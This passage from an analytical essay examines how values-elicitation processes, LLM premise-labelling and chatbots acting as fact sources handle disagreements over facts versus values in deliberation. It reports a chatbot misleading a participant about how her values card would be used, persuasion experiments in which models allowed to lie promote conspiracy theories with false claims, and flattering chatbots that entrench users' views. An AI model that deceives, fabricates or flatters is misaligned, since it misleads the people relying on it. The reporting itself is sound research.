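She accepted this only for Christians. She believed that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would mean encouraging a lie. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. That was misleading, because the institute's stated aim was a single model that works for people of every ideology and culture. She refused again before eventually agreeing to the card "but only with fellow Christians". The card in the transcript doesn't include that condition.

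Her card joined a part of the graph where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's relationship with their faith and their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the process reduces the influence of ideology. But she had begun by saying that abortion is wrong whatever the girl's conscience tells her, and someone who supports abortion rights could endorse the winning value without giving up any part of their position.

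### Does the filter find values or remove disagreements about facts?

There is a good case for the filter. A chatbot advising a frightened girl about abortion doesn't need to settle whether abortion is moral, and participants with very different politics may want it to be kind and to help her think. People also repeat slogans they haven't examined. Participants whose first messages were highly ideological were just as likely as others to say the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

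The filter also keeps many false claims out of the result. In the earlier streetlights example, an interviewer would probably have turned the mistaken belief that burglaries had doubled into a concern for people's safety. Ella knew the police figures, but she could share that concern. This would have kept the false claim out of the final statement, which the Habermas Machine might not have done. But the council would still need to know whether burglaries had risen before deciding about the lights.

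The same problem arises with abortion. Suppose two people both want to protect anything that can suffer, but only one believes that a fetus feels pain at 12 weeks. They could approve the same card and still want ChatGPT to tell the girl different things. Finding that they share a value would be useful because it would trace their disagreement to a claim that evidence can address. The moral graph loses this benefit because it records the shared value but not the factual dispute. The designers could keep a separate list of participants' claims so that someone could check the testable ones.

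The question about the Capitol riot shows the limits of values even more clearly, because the user is asking for facts. A card can direct a chatbot to answer thoroughly or without taking sides, but it can't supply the list of weapons.

Values cards have an advantage over a general instruction to be objective. One sample card, "Epistemic Humility", directs attention to the limits of the methods behind a claim and to the difference between facts and speculations. A model could follow that more easily than the public constitution's instruction to be as unbiased and objective as possible, though it would still have to work out which claims are facts.

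Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph when they published it. *OpenAI x DFT* predicts that satisfaction will probably fall once the graph has consequences that some participants dislike.

### Ranking answers at OpenAI

For its 2025 collective alignment survey, OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of proposing principles. Participants saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each and explained their choices. This avoids the problem of everybody supporting a word like "objective", because people have to choose between particular answers.

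A ranking alone can't show whether a person preferred an answer because it seemed accurate or because it fit their politics. For example, one prompt asked whether illegal immigrants are taking jobs from citizens, which economists can study, but three of the four answers argued from cosmopolitan, libertarian and socialist principles. The fourth summarised the debate.

The survey also asked participants whether each prompt had a single correct answer or one that depended on a person's values or culture. Ten of 14 participants said that whether people should stop eating beef depended on values or culture, and one said that the question had a single correct answer. Such responses could help OpenAI find the questions that people regard as factual, although a person who is sure that a correct answer exists can still be wrong about what it is.

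OpenAI then looked for changes to its Model Spec that would reduce disagreement with the participants. A reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together, and a researcher separately proposed changes after reading the responses. Staff adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The participants did not vote on the final proposals.

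During the review, OpenAI's staff considered matters that the participants' examples couldn't reveal, such as whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation possible. It makes sense for people with access to evidence about misuse to assess that risk. But the staff also decided how much risk to accept in return for more open political discussion, which is a value judgment.

### From rankings to reasons

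In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released a successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which records why people prefer an answer. It uses criteria from the same survey, in which participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while the core version has up to four popular ones per prompt that the researchers considered compatible.

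One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Under one criterion in the full version, the answer should stay neutral "unless there is overwhelming evidence" either way. This is a rule for when to treat a disputed question as settled, which the public constitution had lacked. It doesn't specify how much evidence is overwhelming, but it gives people a threshold to argue about.

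The core version dropped that rule. Under its criteria, a response should include statistics from real trials and arguments on both sides that let users reach their own conclusion. If economists found overwhelming evidence on basic income, a model that reported their conclusion could score lower than one that left the matter open. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

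Deciding which criteria are compatible also involves values. Under the core criteria, a model responding to a parent who wants to talk to a child about their beliefs on being gay should avoid personal opinions and affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Someone who regards that legitimacy as settled will see no conflict between these requirements, but a religious conservative will.

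To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores therefore predict preferences to some extent, but the test did not measure accuracy. If a criterion is that an answer should include statistics, an answer with invented figures could score as well as one with real figures unless someone checks them.

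## Using language models to sort disagreements into facts and values

Language models can sort the claims on both sides of a debate and look for where the sides diverge. This could help organisers, because research may settle a disagreement about a fact but is unlikely to settle one about values. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried this on the debate about AI risk. They used 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests talk for two or three hours and include many prominent AI researchers and executives.

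### From a conversation to a chain of premises

Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did most tasks separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and chose one or wrote a corrected version.

The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summary into conclusions and their premises. They labelled each premise as one of five types. Truong and colleagues illustrate three of these with claims about crime, and the table adds similar examples for the other two types, forecasts and definitions.

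| Type | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact | Something is or was the case | Crime has risen by 5% |
| Forecast | Something will happen, with no cause given | Crime will rise next year |
| Causal claim | One thing affects another | More police patrols will reduce crime |
| Definition | What a term covers | Crime includes unpaid parking fines |
| Value | Something is good, bad or more important | Public safety matters more than privacy |

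The models also added unstated premises that a guest's argument depended on. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, and the models added the premise that this would be bad. About 96% of the chains contained at least one added premise.

Finally, the models paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one on the same topic and looked for the earliest conflict, one that did not depend on any other. Suppose one guest expects AI to cause mass unemployment and another doesn't. If the first thinks machines will also do any new jobs, and the second thinks new technology always creates work for people, their forecasts differ because of an earlier disagreement about causes.

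### Where the two sides part

In September 2026, Truong and colleagues revised the study, adding later episodes and a debate about AI and human relationships. The table compares each type's share of all premises with its share of the earliest conflicts. The figures are averages across 7,477 pairs of arguments about extinction, 833 about jobs and 255 about relationships.

| Debate | | Facts | Forecasts | Causes | Definitions | Values |
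|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All premises | 39% | 11% | 29% | 5% | 17% |
| | Earliest conflicts | 19% | 26% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Jobs | All premises | 34% | 19% | 29% | 2% | 16% |
| | Earliest conflicts | 8% | 48% | 38% | under 1% | 7% |
| Relationships | All premises | 34% | 12% | 24% | 4% | 26% |
| | Earliest conflicts | 7% | 11% | 42% | 10% | 30% |

The sides rarely disagreed about current facts when they discussed jobs or relationships. On extinction, they did so almost one time in five, still only half as often as expected from the number of factual premises.

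The two sides still relied on different facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who finds extinction scenarios implausible, pointed out that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements. Yampolskiy noted that users can already trick AI systems into ignoring their restrictions. Both statements can be true, so the method finds no factual conflict between them, although LeCun and Yampolskiy evidently disagree about which is the better guide to superintelligent AI. An advisory board choosing facts for a briefing would have to deal with that disagreement.

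The results on values are less stable. In the 2025 version, values accounted for 1% of the earliest conflicts about extinction, and Truong and colleagues concluded that neither extinction nor jobs involved significant moral disagreement. In the revision, that share was 11%. Definitions fell from 17% to 4%, while facts stayed at 19%. Both the arguments and the procedure had changed, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

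The method may also undercount disagreements about values. A chain usually describes an outcome before evaluating it, so a search for the earliest conflict tends to find other kinds of conflict first. In the revised extinction debate, disagreements about values made up 16% of all conflicts but 11% of the earliest ones.

Guests left more than 90% of the moral premises in the 2025 data unstated, so the models had to supply them. If the models give both sides the premise that human extinction would be bad, the sides will appear to agree, even though they might still disagree about how much risk of extinction to accept in return for curing diseases.

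### One sentence, several possible labels

The models traced the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to a single pair of premises. LeCun's premise was that "AI behavior can be controlled through design", while Yampolskiy's was that controlling superintelligent AI is "fundamentally impossible". The models classified this as a disagreement about current facts.

LeCun's premise does have the form of a factual statement, since he asserts that something is the case without explaining why. But another reader could call it a causal claim, because it is about how design affects behaviour. A third could call it a forecast about superintelligent systems, which nobody had built when LeCun spoke. The meaning of "controlled" is also open. A system that follows 999 of 1,000 instructions may count as controlled if the one failure is a misspelt email, but not if it is a released virus.

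Small changes in wording can change the label. "Good design keeps AI under control" makes nearly the same claim as LeCun's premise but better fits the definition of a causal claim. This is a particular problem here because the models labelled sentences from their own summaries instead of the guests' exact words.

Other premises in the same two arguments raise similar questions. The models labelled all of these as facts.

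| Premise | Speaker | Another possible label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence "does not inherently lead to a desire for domination" | LeCun | Causal claim | It denies that one thing produces another |
| "A global pause in AI development is not feasible" | Yampolskiy | Forecast | It depends on what governments will do |
| "Current efforts in AI safety are inadequate" | Yampolskiy | Value | It depends on how much safety is enough |

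Relabelling the first two would strengthen the finding that the sides seldom disagree about current facts. Relabelling the third would add value premises, and so more places where a conflict over values could appear.

Truong and colleagues had to make some of these choices themselves. In one pair, the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom disagreed about whether assigning probabilities to AI risks is valid. The models labeled the disagreement "epistemological", which was not one of the five types, so the researchers reclassified it as a disagreement about values. It could equally be a disagreement about how much the evidence can support.

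From more than 21,000 conflicts, the researchers also excluded 20 that had received two labels, such as fact and forecast. Mixed cases are probably much more common than this suggests, because the procedure required one label per conflict and the models nearly always gave only one.

### How the researchers checked the results

Two people reviewed 200 of the extracted chains. Neither found any invented content, and both accepted 196 of the chains without reservations. This is good evidence that the models reported the guests' arguments accurately, but the reviewers did not check whether each premise had the right label.

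The evidence on labels comes from comparing the models. When DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict, they gave it the same label 83% to 87% of the time, depending on the debate. But 74% of the conflicts about extinction were found by both models. If the rate of agreement on labels was the same for all of these, both models found and gave the same label to about 63% of the conflicts about extinction.

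Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, in which language models identified the sources of conflict in short written scenarios nearly as well as people did, but tended to attribute too many conflicts to beliefs about causes. The same tendency may explain part of the finding that causal claims were the most common source of disagreement about both extinction and relationships.

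### Trained annotators disagree too

Testing a model's labels requires correct answers to compare them with, and people don't always agree on what those are. Park and Cardie (2018), in *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments*, had annotators label 731 public comments, mostly from consumers and debt collectors, on a proposed US rule about debt collection. They aimed to help software show people what their comments lacked, since a factual claim needs evidence and a value judgment needs a reason.

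The annotators divided the comments into 4,931 statements and references. They labeled 44% as value judgments, 23% as testimony about the writer's own experience, 17% as policy proposals, 16% as facts, and the remaining few as references to sources. Testimony has its own category because it concerns facts that outsiders usually can't check, such as whether a debt collector ignored a request to stop calling.

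Two annotators labelled each comment independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. Park and Cardie report the agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators scored 0.648 when labeling statements by type, slightly below 0.667, the minimum Klaus Krippendorff suggested for even tentative conclusions. If they used each label about as often as it appears in the final corpus, labeling at random would have led them to disagree on about 70% of the statements, and their score implies that they disagreed on about 25%.

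Many of the annotators' disagreements were over whether to label a statement as value or fact, or as value or testimony. One commenter wrote, "Unfortunate, but yes they are allowed to deny due process". The first word is a judgment and the rest is a claim about the law. The annotators had to decide whether the commenter mainly wanted to express a feeling or to state a fact. Splitting the sentence would have avoided the choice, but Park and Cardie note that smaller units are harder for software to separate.

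Some of the published examples are debatable too. The annotators labelled as a fact the statement that banks "can simply add this provision" to their loan agreements, though "simply" involves a judgment about how easy this would be. They labelled as a value judgment the statement that another system was more complex than the debt industry would need, though an engineer could investigate part of that claim by comparing the system with the industry's needs.

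### How well people tell facts from opinions

Participants in a deliberation have no training in sorting disagreements into facts and values. In 2018, the Pew Research Center asked Americans to classify ten statements as fact or opinion, regardless of whether they agreed with them. On average, they classified 69% correctly, but guessing would have given 50%.

Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, analysed a 2019 survey that used the same ten statements and two more. The average score was 60%, and 46% of respondents did no better than chance. The table gives some of the results.

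| Statement, in brief | Correct answer, according to the researchers | Correct in 2018 | Correct in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in the United States | Fact | 77% | 70% |
| Immigrants in the country illegally have some constitutional rights | Fact | 54% | 54% |
| ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory in 2017 | Fact | 68% | 73% |
| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old | Fact | Not asked | 26% |
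| A $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the economy | Opinion | 73% | 69% |
| Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient | Opinion | 71% | 61% |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | Opinion | 80% | 73% |

The statement about the Earth's age is false, but the researchers counted it as a statement of fact because evidence can disprove it. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people called it an opinion because they thought others were entitled to believe it. They argue that this makes misinformation harder to correct, since someone who regards a claim as an opinion may see no need to consider the evidence.

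Party loyalty made sorting less accurate. In the Pew study that Brewminate (2025) republished, both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to call a statement factual if it appealed to their side. Mettler and Mondak found that the more warmly people felt towards one party's politicians than the other's, the stronger this bias was. People with more education and political knowledge made fewer random errors but almost as many partisan ones.

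Some partisan answers may not be sincere. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair studied "expressive responding", in which people give survey answers that support their side instead of saying what they think. As their title indicates, reducing this made people less partisan but no better at telling facts from opinions.

The difficulty isn't limited to the United States. *That's just, like, your opinion*, a survey in ten European countries, found that people had considerable trouble classifying six statements about the European Union.

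When a process asks participants which claims need checking, their answers may reflect their politics if they regard their own side's claims as facts and the other side's as opinions. The same could be true of answers to OpenAI's survey, which asked people whether a prompt had a single correct answer.

The researchers' own answers are also open to dispute. Mettler and Mondak now consider the ISIS statement borderline because people can disagree about what portion is "significant", even though ISIS had lost 95% of its territory by the end of 2017. The minimum wage statement contains a causal claim that economists can study, and the government waste statement can be partly checked. Some people who gave "wrong" answers may have noticed these problems.

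Pew tested two statements that it regarded as borderline from the start. One, that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism, is a prediction. The other, that voter fraud had "undermined" election results, depends on how much fraud it takes to undermine a result. Most people called both statements opinions.

### Tests on deliberation transcripts

Sorting is harder in a conversation, where people often imply their values without stating them. Singh (2026) tested three small language models (Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*. The task was to find the values in a transcript, the conflicts between those values, and the points on which speakers agreed.

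Singh developed the instructions using five debates from the British House of Commons and tested the models on six invented conversations about public safety. Two people separately annotated the transcripts to provide the correct answers. In the test conversations, they identified 84 items between them, but only 28 appeared on both lists. Their agreement was 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical lists.

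The annotators then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list. They kept all the shared items, 86% of those that only the first annotator had found, and 23% of those that only the second had found. The first annotator had therefore found about 65 of the 68 items on the final list, so a model could lose marks for reading a conversation the way the second annotator did.

Singh scored the models by comparing their answers with this list and by having another language model judge the answers. Gemma 2 did best on the first measure and Mistral on the second. Overall, the two sets of scores had a slightly negative correlation, so an organiser's choice of model would depend on which measure they used.

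In the first round of early trials, Singh used a fourth small model, Llama 3.1, to refine the instructions. About 74% of the values it listed matched the annotators' list, but it found only 31% of the values on that list. Only 11% of the value conflicts it reported were correct. A common error was reporting a conflict when one speaker was weighing two options.

Singh also describes a test by Babatunde and colleagues, who used language models to classify contributions to large online deliberations. Giving the models worked examples helped them identify and categorise answers, but not arguments.

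All of Singh's models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably find more of the values. But a stronger model can't be tested properly against one reader's list if another careful reader would have written a different one. One solution would be to keep both readers' lists and record where they differ. An organiser could then see whether a model had made a mistake or had taken one side of a reasonable disagreement.

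### Claims that are neither facts nor values

Forecasts are hard to classify in most of these schemes. Park and Cardie count a claim as a fact only if people can verify it when it is made, so predictions don't qualify, yet the scheme has no separate category for them. Pew treated its prediction as borderline. In the podcast debate about jobs, the two sides disagreed most often about forecasts.

A forecast differs from a value judgment because events will eventually show whether it was right. But a group that has to decide now can't wait for the result. The outcome may also depend on the decision. If a citizens' assembly recommends retraining for workers and the government provides it, a forecast of mass unemployment may turn out wrong even though it was reasonable at the time.

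Presenting a forecast as a fact can make it look too certain, as with Oregon's findings. But treating it as a value ignores that some forecasters have much better records than others. Showing several forecasts with their assumptions, as with the Korean evacuation estimates, is more useful. In the 2025 version of the podcast study, about 70% of the causal disagreements about jobs concerned whether earlier technological changes are a good guide to AI. Participants could examine that question by comparing AI with past inventions, though history can't settle it.

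Causal claims can have the same problem. Truong and colleagues consider some of them testable, such as claims about the effects of regulation. They think evidence can do little to settle others, such as whether the danger comes from people misusing AI or from the nature of advanced AI.

Definitions raise a different difficulty, because evidence cannot show that a definition is false. For example, Yampolskiy distinguishes three kinds of risk from superintelligent AI: the destruction of humanity, extreme suffering, and a loss of meaning because machines do everything better than people. Someone could agree that AI will take away many people's sense of purpose but reject the prediction that it will destroy humanity. Whether they accept Yampolskiy's conclusion that the risks are "catastrophic" depends on whether the word covers a loss of purpose.

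Choosing a definition of "catastrophic risk" is partly practical, since some definitions are clearer than others. It also involves values, because using one term for extinction and a loss of purpose suggests that both are grave enough to belong together. If a survey asked only about "catastrophic risk", two participants might give the same answer while worrying about different things. The organisers could avoid this by asking about each risk separately.

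A claim's label also can't show whether people trust the same sources. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes disputes, on subjects such as abortion, in which the sides disagree about evidence and expertise as well as values. Two participants might agree that a vaccine's safety is a factual question, but one might accept a health agency's figures while the other thinks the agency is hiding deaths. Organisers who correctly sorted the claim as factual would know to look for evidence, but they would still have to find a source that both participants would trust.

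## Chatbots as the source of facts in a deliberation

The advisory board for a deliberative poll approves one text before the event, and every participant reads it. A chatbot writes a new answer to each question, so nobody can approve its answers in advance. Organisers can choose the model, its instructions and the documents it uses, and can check the answers afterwards. Tessler and colleagues left aside the quality of information in their work on the Habermas Machine, but they have asked whether language models could improve it. Other developers have begun to build chatbots that supply facts.

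Many voters already use chatbots this way. About half of American adults use chatbots, and four in ten use them to search for information, according to a June 2026 Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles County voter who photographed a ballot with dozens of local contests and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude at first declined to answer.

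### What the systems draw on

BallotBot, a chatbot that takes its answers from California's official voter guide, is the system closest to a conventional briefing. The guide contains impartial analyses of each ballot measure and arguments from both sides. In October 2024, Ash, Galletta and Opocher's *BallotBot* tested the chatbot on 1,463 Californians, who received either the chatbot or the guide itself and answered questions about a measure on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Chatbot users did 18% better on questions whose answers lay deep in the guide. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer.

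A week later, without either source, the two groups scored about the same. That result matters less in a deliberation than in an election campaign, because participants could consult the chatbot while talking.

A town in North Rhine-Westphalia tried a similar design in a citizens' assembly. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes the assembly as the first German mini-public to offer participants a purpose-built AI system. The organisers filled its database with information from the assembly's experts, and participants could question it whenever they liked. Anyone who trusted the experts had reason to trust the database, but it could not supply anything the experts had left out. Democracy Technologies reports a French version that lets outsiders ask an AI what was said at a citizens' convention.

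Stanford's AI tool for discussing ballot measures moderates the discussion but does not supply the facts. According to Zócalo Public Square's *This Poll Makes You Deliberate*, its developers were seeking funding in 2024 for a digital deliberative poll on competing California tax amendments. The software would run groups of ten, limit each speech to 45 seconds and encourage quiet members to talk. Participants would put their questions to human experts with different views.

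CivicChats, from the University of Chicago, gives the AI a larger role. The university's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes three modes. One explains what a ballot measure does and the main considerations, another argues against the user's position, and the third asks which values lie behind that position. This puts facts and values in different conversations, although choosing the "main" considerations involves a judgment about what matters. The developers are still studying whether the tool helps voters.

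In 2026, results from AI-simulated citizens' juries appeared in an official voters' pamphlet in Lane County, Oregon. Clay Shentrup, a software engineer, could not afford a real Citizens' Initiative Review, so he had Claude simulate one with 23 jurors, Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026) reported. He gave Claude all the information he could find on three measures and submitted the results as arguments for the pamphlet. The simulated jurors rejected a "Watersheds Bill of Rights" by 13 votes to 10, after concluding that the law could not achieve clean water.

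That conclusion is a prediction about how a law would work. In a real review, the measure's supporters could have challenged that prediction before the vote. Here one person chose the material and one model produced all 23 opinions, so the vote is not evidence that 13 separate judgments agreed. Shentrup called the project a demonstration.

AI can also write the briefing. In *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Mowbray tested an early version of ChatGPT and found that it summarised the ethical and legal issues in assisted dying well. But it gave no personal testimony, tended to agree with the stance of the prompt and often cited sources that did not exist. Mowbray wrongly gives the British government's Net Zero Strategy as an example of a false source, since the government published a document with that name in October 2021.

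DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, would limit AI to supporting tasks. It accepts AI that turns an information pack into a podcast or sorts citizens' questions for the experts, but not AI that weighs competing perspectives on citizens' behalf. Even sorting has some influence on which facts citizens hear, since the experts may never answer a question the software ranks low.

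### Can a chatbot correct false beliefs?

Some of the best evidence for AI as a source of facts comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation to try to change their minds. A control group discussed something unrelated.

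Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, the effect had not faded two months later. The researchers corrected their published data in September 2026. The corrected record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reports 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still reports a reduction of about 20%.

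The chatbot responded to each person's own arguments, which a printed briefing can do only if its writers anticipated them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out whether this tailoring explained the effect.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
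| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI told to use no evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Only the version without evidence clearly differed from the standard one, though differences smaller than about six points could have gone undetected. The effect therefore seems to come mainly from facts and arguments, not from friendliness or apparent neutrality.

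A second experiment, with GPT-5.2, is more useful to organisers because it also tested a single message, which people can check before sending. A message tailored to the person's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation. An organiser could collect each participant's questions, have a model draft replies and let an advisory board correct them. Participants would get personal answers that had been vetted, though checking the replies for 500 people would be a lot of work.

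The researchers in these experiments could reasonably assume that belief ought to fall, an advantage that most deliberations lack. On a question such as rent control, nobody can measure success by whether opinion moves in a particular direction.

### Persuasive but less accurate

A chatbot can also use apparent facts to mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed a version of GPT-4o to argue either for or against it, allowing the model to lie. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

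Participants rated both versions of the chatbot similarly for bias, and thought the one promoting conspiracies gave them more new information. Stanford's organisers offered participants' evaluations as proof that the 2021 climate poll was fair, but in this experiment nobody could have detected the misleading chatbot from such ratings.

The researchers then told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief by about as much (11 points), but when it promoted a conspiracy theory, belief rose by only 4.6 points. An automated check found that about 6% of its claims supporting the theories were clearly false. These false claims may explain some of the remaining rise, and selective use of true facts may explain the rest. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

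*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on ordinary political questions. In them, 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues. The experiments compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive.

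An AI with web access also checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten. A participant would therefore have read nine or ten inaccurate claims in one conversation, up from about two.

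The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. A model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts, so the errors may be a by-product of asking for so many claims. An organiser who wants accuracy could ask for fewer claims.

It would be unfair to judge a briefing tool by models told to persuade, but telling a model only to inform doesn't guarantee that it will have little influence. In *Just the Facts*, the model told only to inform changed beliefs about as much as the one told to persuade.

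The balance between opposing sides could also suffer if only one used AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competed against 56 elite debaters in written conversations. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received further coaching. Organisers who put an AI on an expert panel could impose similar limits, much as Stanford's software limits how long participants speak.

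### Asking questions instead of supplying facts

Another Stanford project, deliberation.io, avoids some of these risks by using an AI that asks people to explain the arguments for their position and adds no outside information. Washington, D.C. began using the platform in city proceedings in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025).

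José Ramón Enríquez tested this in two experiments with 5,000 participants, reported in *Beyond argumentation*. The first, on gun restrictions related to mental health, compared the questioning with reflective writing, an AI that helped people manage their emotions, and an AI that corrected their grammar. Questioning moderated extreme positions more than the alternatives did. The second experiment compared questioning with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate, and participants donated more across party lines.

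People became more moderate because they considered other perspectives, but the quality of their arguments did not improve. After a month, the effects had partly faded. Because the AI supplied no facts, it could neither slant the evidence nor correct mistakes. Someone who wrongly believed that a policy had doubled crime might become more tolerant of opponents and still believe it. A more moderate view is also not necessarily more accurate, because the evidence sometimes supports one side.

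### When models guess

Even a model that isn't set up to persuade anyone may guess wrongly instead of replying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong guesses among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly.

The share of all answers that are wrong depends on both this rate and how much a model knows. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest. It gives 12 wrong answers and declines eight times. A second model that answers 60 correctly and guesses on 10% of the rest gives four wrong answers and declines 36 times. The first model is more informative, but its users can't tell which 12 of its 92 answers are wrong.

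The second model may be the better choice for a deliberation, because a participant who gets no answer can ask a human expert. The choice is harder for a voter alone at home. Giving a model a vetted document should reduce guessing on questions the document covers. For other questions, the organisers would have to tell the model to say it has no answer, and test whether it does.

### What counts as a political lean

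A model could answer every factual question correctly and still favour one party. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite studies by Motoki and colleagues (2024) and Westwood and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models' answers on political topics can be slanted. When Westwood and colleagues had Americans compare models' answers, the participants, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Both studies predate the models of autumn 2026.

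Measuring how far a model leans left or right requires first deciding which questions have a factual answer. A test might have ten statements that divide left-wing and right-wing voters. If a model agrees with the left on seven and with the right on three, it seems to lean left by four. But two of the seven might be that humans are causing global warming and that Barack Obama was born in the United States. Both are true, so agreeing with them isn't evidence of a lean. Without them, the model leans left by two.

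Suppose a third statement is that a higher minimum wage would not reduce employment. A tester who regards this as established would remove it too, reducing the lean to one. Another tester, who thinks the evidence is mixed, would keep it and count the model's agreement as political. The two testers would score the same model's answers differently because they disagree about whether the statement is an established fact.

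Asking the public to judge the answers doesn't avoid the problem, because someone who believes that Obama was born abroad may see a correct answer as slanted. A company that trained its model to satisfy everyone could end up with a model that hedges on his birthplace. But if testers remove every statement on which they think the left is right, their test can miss a real slant. They could publish the result for each statement, so that readers can recalculate the score with their own list of facts.

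A chatbot's answer can also favor one side through its choice of facts, as a human-written briefing can. An answer about the minimum wage might cite three sound studies that found no job losses and omit three that found some.

### One supplier and many private conversations

The case for getting facts from AI rests largely on reach and cost. Enríquez and colleagues note that even well-funded deliberative polls usually involve no more than a few hundred people. Most voters will never attend one, but they can ask a chatbot a question at any hour, in their own language, for very little money. For them the alternative to AI is often a campaign leaflet rather than a vetted briefing. Unlike a briefing booklet, a chatbot can also explain an answer again to someone who didn't understand it.

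One objection is that a single company would supply the facts to everyone and could change them without the organisers noticing. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. An organiser who tested the older version and then used the newer one would have had little idea how accurate the newer one was. Fixing the version in advance would prevent this.

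Using models from several companies might also help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how six companies' models changed people's opinions. This is reassuring if the worry is that one company's model has an unusual slant, but comparing the models' answers won't reveal a mistake they all share.

The other main objection is that the opposing camps cannot inspect participants' private conversations with a chatbot. In South Korea, the Korean Nuclear Society could dispute 19 passages because both camps had the same sourcebook. If 500 participants had each asked a chatbot about Japanese electricity prices instead, some might have received figures in dollars and others in yen, and neither camp would have known.

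People are also poor at noticing when a chatbot flatters them. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which chatbots that agreed with users made their views more extreme and more certain, yet the users thought these chatbots were unbiased. In a small group, somebody would probably have disagreed with them. This difference may explain why the spread of opinion shrank in the deliberative polls but grew slightly after the conversations that Hewitt and colleagues studied. They suggest flattery as a cause but did not test it, and the growth was not significantly greater than in the control group.

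Organisers could answer much of the objection by publishing the conversations without names, as the researchers who studied conspiracy beliefs did. If each of 500 participants received 25 factual claims, the two camps would have 12,500 to check. Many would be repeats, so software could group them and let each camp check the most common ones first. Participants would have to know beforehand that their conversations would be published, and some might then avoid asking questions that made them look ignorant or prejudiced.

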